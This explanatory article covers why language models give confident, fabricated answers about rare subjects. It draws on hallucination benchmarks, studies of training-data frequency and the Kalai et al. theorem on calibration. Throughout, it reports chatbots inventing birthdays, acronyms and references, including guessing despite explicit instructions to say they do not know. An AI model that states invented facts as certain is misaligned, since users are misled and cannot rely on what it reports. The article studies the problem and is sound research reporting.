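# Why language models give confident wrong answers on rare subjects, and why training rewards them for not admitting ignorance

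## What counts as a confident wrong answer, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models. They rarely get the capital of a country wrong, but they often give specific, fluent, false answers about people, places and topics that few documents discuss, when they could have replied "I don't know". Researchers call these false answers hallucinations.

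In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday. They told the model to respond with a day and month if it knew. In three separate attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, doesn't give the exact date but places it in autumn, so all three answers were wrong. Even without that information, a reader could tell that at least two were false because all three differ.

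Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a second case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three made up an answer. ChatGPT first said that the letters can mean different things, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the initials, and said the fund was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

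### The basic terms

A hallucination here means a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. "Confident" describes how the answer reads, whatever was happening inside the model. The answer "15-06", for example, carries no sign of doubt. Some hallucinations contradict the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the word was in the question. The errors that matter for rare subjects are those that contradict facts outside the prompt, as the birthday and PGGB answers do.

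Hallucinations are hard to count in long answers because a single paragraph can mix true, false and vague claims, so researchers often measure them using short questions with one checkable answer.

Models learn in two broad stages. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it tends to continue with a date, because a date usually follows such words, but the date is often invented. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Developers often use post-training to reduce hallucinations. The chatbots in the two examples had been through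 both stages.

They failed to abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Asking for more context can serve the same purpose, and would have been a sensible reply to the PGGB question.

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration measures how closely such estimates match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. This doesn't require much forecasting skill. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is also calibrated, but those forecasts are nearly useless because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

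Calibration is also different from not hallucinating, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with two extreme cases. A model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, is perfectly calibrated but always hallucinates. If every answer were correct and its confidence were still 0%, it would never hallucinate, but its calibration would be the worst possible.

### Accuracy and hallucination rate

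Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A reliably answers 60 questions correctly and guesses on the other 40. Model B reliably answers 55 correctly, abstains on 40 and guesses on 5. For simplicity, assume every guess is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Hallucination rate | 40 of 40, or 100% | 5 of 45, or 11% |

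Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and A's is higher. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and B's is far lower. Someone who relied on A would get 60 true answers and 40 false ones that look just as credible. Someone who relied on B would get 55 true answers and 5 false ones.

Real models show this pattern too. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. The hallucination rate, as defined above, is about 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. A test that reports only accuracy would still rank o4-mini higher, which most users would consider the wrong order.

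A "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows what the wrong answers were divided by. Some researchers, including Kalai and colleagues in one of their experiments, divide by all questions, and it is also possible to divide by only the questions a model attempted. Model B's rate would then be 5% or 8%, respectively, instead of 11%, with no change in its behaviour. Model A's would drop from 100% to 40% with either method.

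### The AA-Omniscience benchmark

The 11% version is the one that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. The aim was questions that only an expert in the field could answer. One asks in which county a 79-acre farm lay that was at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court. (Faulkner County. The sample wrong answer is Polk County, which is also a real county in Arkansas, and this is exactly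 what makes such errors hard to spot.)

The models get no web search or documents, so the test measures what they can recall unaided. The models are instructed to admit when they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A model that guesses on this test is therefore going against an explicit instruction.

A second model then sorts each reply into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested precision, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Writing *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of replies in each class, in that order, the three scores are:

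- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and an abstention leaves the score unchanged. In the invented example, Model A would score 20 and Model B 50.

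A model that declined every question on the benchmark would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models when the test came out in November 2025. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions. All the questions are in English and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries, so the scores are a poor guide to how models perform on other languages and regions. The questions are also chosen to be difficult, so a hallucination rate of 50% means that a model gave a wrong answer to half of the hard questions it failed to get right, not that half of its everyday answers are false.

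### How current models score

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) of any model on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis' knowledge test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% on its medium setting.

Where does Fable 5.2 stand on guessing? Its two scores are enough for an estimate. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the percentage wrong must be 79 − 67 = 12. The percentage that Fable 5.2 did not get right is 100 − 79 = 21. Its hallucination rate is therefore

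(79 − 67) / (100 − 79) = 12 / 21, or about 57%.

Both inputs are whole numbers, and rounding alone would allow anything from about 51% to 63%.

The formula gives results close to the rates that Artificial Analysis has published. Claude Fable 5 has a net score of 43 in the August 2026 Artificial Analysis standings and an accuracy of 65.4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). From these figures, the formula yields a rate of 65%, compared with a published rate of 63.6%. For the older Claude 4.1 Opus, it yields 49%, compared with a published 48%. Rounding in the inputs is enough to explain both differences.

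When Fable 5.2, the model with the most knowledge, doesn't know an answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time. This applies to only 21 of every 100 questions, so it gives roughly 12 wrong answers per 100. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%, so it can't give more than 4 wrong answers per 100, however little it knows. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score favours Fable 5.2 because it lets each wrong answer cancel exactly one right answer, and that penalty looks much too small for a drug dose or a legal citation.

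Results were much worse a year earlier. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which launched the test, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a question correctly. The table compares some of those first results with those of the later Claude Fable models.

| Model | Tested | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
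| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | below 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | below 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 (v1.1) | 79% | about 57% (derived) | 67 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models score lower on the new set for that reason alone, so Fable 5.2 would probably have scored even higher on the old one, but the table can't give an exact gain. The rows above it share a question set, and their best net score rose from 4.8 to 43 in about nine months.

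Nearly all of that rise came from greater knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5, accuracy rose by 29 points, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 48% to 64%. The newer model gives fewer wrong answers overall (about 22 per 100 questions, down from 31) because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge, but it is more likely to invent an answer where gaps remain.

In other releases, accuracy and the tendency to guess changed independently. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in late 2025 with a net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy. Its hallucination rate was 88%, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Claude Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also guessed more often, and the two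 changes cancelled out in the net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the net score jumped with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose only modestly.

A model can have a very low hallucination rate even if it recalls few facts. In Artificial Analysis' August standings, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with around a billion parameters. Among models whose parameters are public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with size, but that hallucination rates were not consistently lower in larger models.

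## How does the amount of text about a subject affect what a model can recall?

Accuracy rises with a model's size, as the AA-Omniscience results showed, but a single model can recall a lot about one subject and almost nothing about another. Much of the difference comes from how many documents in the training text discuss each subject.

### Counting the documents

Most companies keep their training text private, so researchers who want to count documents have to use models whose developers published it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two such families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They used software to record which people, places and things each document mentioned, across 2.1 terabytes of text. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante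 and Florence. The count is rough, because in a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the biggest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 documents relevant to the question, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000.

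The documents have to connect the subject with the answer. When fewer than five documents contained both names, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer, no longer helped to predict accuracy. So a fact can be rare even if its subject isn't. Adam Kalai's birthday is probably an example. Kalai publishes research, so many documents mention him, but few are likely to give the date.

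Two studies tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. *CoLoTa* (Toroghi, Guo and Sanner, 2025)
changed the subjects of questions but kept the reasoning the same. One original question is whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were president. The new version is whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. Both require comparing two sets of dates. Across 3,300 such questions and claims, models including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o hallucinated notably more often than on the originals.

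This is only a correlation, so Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. Then they took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of C4) and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models barely differed, because the first had also done badly on those. This is good evidence that relevant documents improve recall, but nearly all of it comes from common facts. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which by itself made it slightly worse.

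Later work found the same relationship in a newer open model, OLMo, and across several languages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalls it. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

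### Popular and obscure subjects

Kandpal and colleagues counted only right answers, but Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, also recorded whether a model abstained. They generated 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge, and ranked the subjects by popularity, using measures such as the number of votes a film has on IMDb. They divided each ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each accounting for a third of the total popularity. The head of the film ranking has 767 titles, and the tail has more than 7.5 million, or over 99.9% of the films.

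Sun and colleagues told 16 models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident, and included an example of such a reply. The table gives the results for two of the models. The rows for wrong answers include partly wrong answers.

| | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: accuracy | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4: wrong, out of all questions | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4: wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 39% | 30% | 20% |
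| Llama 2 70B: accuracy | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B: wrong, out of all questions | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 70B: wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 36% | 38% | 41% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both recalled less than half as much about obscure (tail) subjects as about popular (head) ones. As subjects became more obscure, GPT-4 declined to answer more often, while Llama 2 declined slightly less often. So although scarce text explains why a model lacks an answer, whether it then guesses depends on more than the amount of text.

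These are old models, and they also scored poorly on popular subjects. GPT-4 scored only 46% even on the most popular tenth of the head questions.

### A formula for recall

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula for how a model's size and the amount of text about a subject together affect recall. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from very broad to very narrow. They couldn't inspect the training text, so they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, as a stand-in for its amount. OpenAlex lists 5.9 million works on education and 32 on school dropout prevention in rural areas.

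An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each of the 8,913 references and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. A language model judged whether each reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two results gives a quality score from 0 to 1. Because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the other four authors checked its verdicts by hand. Their verdicts matched the service's in 94.4% of 301 ratings, and the service never passed a fabricated reference as real.

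Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Quality therefore stays near zero for small models and rare topics, rises through a middle range, and levels off near 1.

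For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in brackets is 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 4 − 5.19, or about −0.62, which gives a score of 0.35. With only 1,000 works, the sum drops by 0.46 and the score falls to 0.25.

How much larger must the model be to get back to 0.35? The size term has to rise by the 0.46 that the topic term lost. If *k* is the factor by which the model grows, then

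1.48 × log₁₀ *k* = 0.46, so *k* = 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2.

A model with about 143 billion parameters would do as well on the rarer topic as the 70-billion-parameter model did on the more common one. From any starting point, a topic ten times rarer needs a model about twice as large.

A topic with ten times as many papers also has many more separate facts to learn, so each fact may appear only a little more often. Comparing topics therefore doesn't show how recall of an individual fact depends on how often it appears. The models could also choose which references to give, so a model asked about education could list ten famous works, while one asked about rural dropout prevention had to produce ten out of roughly 32.

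The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Within a single family of models, the formula accounts for 74% to 94%, although two of the four families had only three models each. Of the 38 models, 37 tended to do better on topics with more works.

Citation counts also support the role of frequency, without relying on topic counts. The real papers named by Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, had a median of 2,419 citations. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the median was 806. Larger models could recall papers that other researchers cite less often.

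The formula fails in several cases. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, although they are the same size, and the formula has no term for the differences in their training. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, tend to score lower than it predicts. The smallest models hardly recalled anything. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Smith and colleagues also tested only English references, and they couldn't vary size and training data separately. Newer models often have more parameters and better data, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the data.

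### Why rare facts disappear

When a training document gives someone's date of birth, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that date a little more probable. Training on millions of other documents then changes the same parameters for other reasons. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that the gain in probability fades along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. Gains can add up if the fact comes up again before they fade, but they mostly don't for a fact that appears only once or twice in the whole collection. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the expected adjustment towards a fact as proportional to how often the fact occurs, so later text can easily overwrite a rare one.

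A model can also store only a limited amount of information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit by training models on biographies of invented people, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the text contained. They counted information in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, and a whole biography, excluding the name, takes about 48.

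The experiments used small models, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on up to 20 million biographies. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. The wording could change each time, so a fact's appearances count even when they aren't identical copies.

A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Yet much larger models still miss facts that are in Wikipedia.

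Other training text also affects how much a model can recall about a subject. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li used only one-eighth of the training text for the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest was filler about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the model's capacity for them fell by a factor of 20. More repetition reduced the loss. With 1,000 appearances, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no filler.

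Then they filled the same seven-eighths with biographies of just 1,000 people, repeated over and over, and the model lost nothing. So rare facts crowd each other out when there are very many of them. Famous facts take up very little room, because a million sentences about who painted the *Mona Lisa* all contain the same fact.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare the use of a model's limited capacity to packing a knapsack. Pretraining reduces the average prediction error over all the text, so the best use of capacity is where it reduces that error most. A set of facts that makes up a tiny share of the text may therefore get no capacity. The model would then start learning those facts suddenly, once their share passes a threshold.

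Gu and colleagues mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and it improved steadily above 30%. Longer training didn't help much. At a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, which had no unrelated text mixed in, 1,000 appearances were enough to fill a model to capacity. How often a fact appears therefore matters less than how often it appears relative to everything else the model could learn. Larger models start to recall the biographies at a lower share, which is one reason they recall more.

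Facts can also interfere with each other after training. A model stores more facts than it has separate places for, so their internal patterns overlap, and recalling one brings up faint traces of others. Smith and colleagues propose that recall succeeds when a fact's signal is stronger than this background noise. More text strengthens the signal, and more parameters reduce the noise, which would explain why both belong in the formula. They note that their data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others.

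### Why the wrong answer often belongs to a better-known neighbour

One question in *Head-to-Tail* is who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The correct answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4's answer was Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a much more famous novel with the same title.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to the wording that two facts share. The questions about the two novels differ only in the year. If the year has too little influence on the prediction, the model names Palahniuk, the most probable author of *Choke* when no year is given. Zhang and colleagues found the same error when they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". It named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay.

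To measure how often a model gives a common fact in place of a rare one, researchers trained models from scratch on pairs of artificial statements that shared some wording, with one statement in each pair appearing more often than the other. The training text contained no false statements, so the models couldn't have copied their errors from it. The relative hallucination rate, *R*, is how often a model gives the common answer to prompts about the rare fact, divided by how often it gives that answer to prompts that call for it. If those rates are 45% and 90%, *R* is 0.5.

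They found that

*R* = α × log(*P* / *P*_c)

where *P* is now the number of common statements for each rare one, and α and *P*_c are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, going from 2:1 to 10:1 raises *R* by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The rate follows the same kind of curve as the shared wording gets longer. In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" separates the right answer from the most famous North Korean, and a model duly named Kim Jong Un. When Zhang and colleagues used the law to predict the errors of models that they had fine-tuned on ordinary-language tasks, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the true rate on average.

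Overshadowing depends on relative frequency, so it can affect even fairly common facts if a related fact is more common. It may matter less for the most obscure subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) groups LLaMA-3-8B's answers by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and separates wrong answers that draw on associations with the subject from those that don't. For the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least popular, 5% were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. These categories don't match overshadowing exactly, but the results suggest that models often have no associations to draw on when a subject is very obscure. The model then gives an answer typical for that kind of question. Qwen3 8B did this in Smith and colleagues' test, where it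 listed at least one first author with the surname "Smith" for each of the 24 topics.

The extreme case is a subject with no text at all. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models to complete lists about people who don't exist, such as 25 manga by "Haru Tanemura". In the Pythia family, models with fewer than a billion parameters often repeated earlier items, and about 15% of their answers were inventions. In larger models, the share of inventions was over 30%. None of them abstained, although the prompt did push them to continue by stating that there were 25 titles. One Pythia model showed the same shift during training, as early versions mostly repeated themselves and later ones gave more correct answers and more invented ones. This shift makes errors harder for users to spot, because a plausible invented title is less obvious than a repeated one and has to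 be checked.

### Would larger models solve the problem?

Models have improved more than early researchers expected. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and concluded that matching people would take more than 10^18 parameters, though their introduction gives 10^15. Even the lower figure is about 600 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and is the largest model of known size in Smith and colleagues' test. Yet the best model now gets 79% of AA-Omniscience's expert-level questions right. That is a different test, but the old extrapolation still looks far too pessimistic, probably because it changed only BLOOM's size and kept its data and training methods fixed. The progress since then can't all be credited to scale, because data and methods have changed too, and the leading companies don't publish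 the sizes of their models.

The most common topic in the *Predictable Confabulations* test, energy, has about 270,000 times as many works as the rarest. According to the paper's formula, a model needs to be only about 49 times larger than another to do as well on the rarest topic as the smaller one does on energy. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, the correlation between topic frequency and quality had almost disappeared.

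Under the formula, a model must be about 30 times larger to recall a topic reliably, with a score of 0.9, than to score 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, where the formula predicts 0.56. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but either figure is 20 to 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many facts would be harder still to recall, because they appear in only one document, while the rural topic has 32 papers.

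Some results suggest that a larger model does not always do better. In *Head-to-Tail*, the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA got 17.8% right, while the 33-billion version, trained on the same data, got 18.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing increases with model size, at least up to 13 billion parameters. I don't think that finding means larger models recall fewer rare facts, since tests with real questions mostly suggest the opposite.

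 They can, however, still mistake a rare fact for a common one.

Collecting more web text doesn't help much, because a subject that is rare in one collection is almost always rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared four collections built by different teams and found that the numbers of documents relevant to each question had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between collections.

Developers can get models to memorise more from the text they already have. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, the twentyfold loss of capacity shrank to a twofold one. They suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve as the marker in real training text. Gu and colleagues' models memorised significantly more biographies when trained on a random subset, because each one appeared more often. Both methods require someone to decide in advance which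 facts are worth learning, and the subset method leaves the other facts out of training.

Jackson and colleagues found that larger models don't consistently guess less. If a fact appears in no training document, as with most people's birthdays, a model of any size has to look it up or abstain.

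## Why does learning to predict text produce invented facts?

A base model makes a sensible prediction when it follows "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a date, even an invented one. People rarely write "was born on" after a name unless they know the date, so a date nearly always comes next. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that hardly anyone breaks off halfway to admit not knowing.

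Training text contains many replies of "I don't know", but each one reflects what its writer didn't know. If someone on a forum replies "no idea" to a question about the boiling point of ethanol, a model can learn how often people give such replies to such questions, but not whether its own parameters contain the boiling point. Confident answers cause the same mismatch between the writer's knowledge and the model's. Leo Gao's 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* attributes it to the model imitating people who may know more than it does. The model then learns to sound as sure as an expert without having the expert's knowledge.

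*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports this pattern in small language models. The experiment took 30 continuations of each prompt and counted phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps". English models trained on web text used them about 4% of the time, whether or not the question resembled their training data. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where such phrases are rare, never went above 0.7%, even on unfamiliar subjects such as time machines. The models hedged no more on unfamiliar questions, even though their word predictions were less certain.

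Predicting text well and writing truthfully are different goals. Kalai and Vempala use the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences like this will nearly always produce falsehoods, because very few combinations of person, food, place and day are true.

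### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume ideal training text, in which every statement is true and "I don't know" may appear often. A model trained on this text could avoid all falsehoods by always replying "I don't know" or by only copying out training documents. But either model would be bad at predicting new text, so they had to base the proof on the goal of pretraining, which is to match the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the text.

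The proof compares generating text with a simpler task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels a text as valid or as an error. Half of the test texts are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible errors, each equally likely to appear. A classifier can learn to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" because spelling follows patterns, but it can't learn to reject a false birthday for someone who doesn't appear in its training data.

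Any language model can do this task without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- The error rate is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
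- The misclassification rate is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong. Flipping a coin would give 1/2.
- |*V*| is the number of valid texts. Dividing it by |*E*| gives a small number when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the texts above the threshold, add up the probabilities that the model gives them, and compare the total with how often such texts occur in the source of the training text. The difference is δ.

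A second version of the theorem covers answers to questions. It replaces |*V*| with the largest number of valid answers to any question, and |*E*| with the smallest number of wrong answers.

### Why the inequality holds

The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately.

Above the threshold, the model's classification mistakes are errors to which it assigns too much probability. Errors make up half the test in equal shares, so each one is 1/(2|*E*|) of it. But the model generates each of these errors with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that share, so they add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

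Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts to which the model assigns too little probability. Suppose these make up a share *b* of the training source, and so *b*/2 of the test. Calibration requires the model to generate texts from below the threshold with a total probability of at least *b* − δ. Valid texts can account for only a small part of this, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because there are at most |*V*| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *b* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

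If a person's birthday never appears in the training text and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates, but the true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

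If the model always replied "I don't know" to this question, its error rate would be zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem. If the text source always gives the date, δ would be 1, because the model would put all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the source. A model that always gave the same wrong date would also have a δ of 1, so a large δ doesn't guarantee that a model avoids errors.

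### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *q*(*x*) over the training text, where *q*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to text *x*. The loss is high when the model gives low probabilities to texts in the training data.

Suppose texts above the threshold make up 50% of the training source, but the model generates them 60% of the time. Now multiply the model's probabilities for those texts by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. If *P* is the 50% and *Q* the 60%, the loss changes by

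−*P* log *s* + log(1 + (*s* − 1)*Q*)

At *s* = 1, the slope of this expression is *Q* − *P*, and its size is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in *s* lowers the loss. In this example, the best factor is 2/3, which brings the model's 60% down to 50%.

A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ. Base models are often well calibrated on related measures. The base version of GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although later training weakened this calibration. An auditor with access to the model could estimate δ directly by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of generated texts above it.

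A model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of 0 without having learned anything. The argument applies to any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text, whether or not the model writes one word at a time.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The minimum error rate depends on how hard the facts are to classify. Kalai and colleagues call the hardest case "arbitrary facts", where each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes says "I don't know", and both count as valid.

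If the training text never answers a question, the model can't depend on the answer. The proof therefore treats the correct answer as if someone drew it at random after training. The model's expected misclassification rate on that question is 1/2, whichever dates it labels as valid. Doubling this gives 1, so the overall error rate must be at least roughly the share of future examples that answer a question the training text didn't.

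A method from Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates that share from the training text. Suppose a training set has ten mentions of birthdays. Five are Einstein's, three are Marie Curie's, and two private individuals have one each. If one mention is removed at random, the chance that the other nine don't include the same person is 2 in 10, because only the two private individuals are mentioned just once. The removed mention stands in for the next one, so about 20% of future mentions should concern someone new.

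This 20% is the singleton rate. It is a share of mentions, not of people, and half the people in the example appear only once. The theorem for arbitrary facts is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The term with *N* allows for bad luck in which examples the training set happens to include.

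The bound would hold even if a model perfectly remembered every fact it had seen once, because those facts are used only to estimate how much never appeared in the training data.

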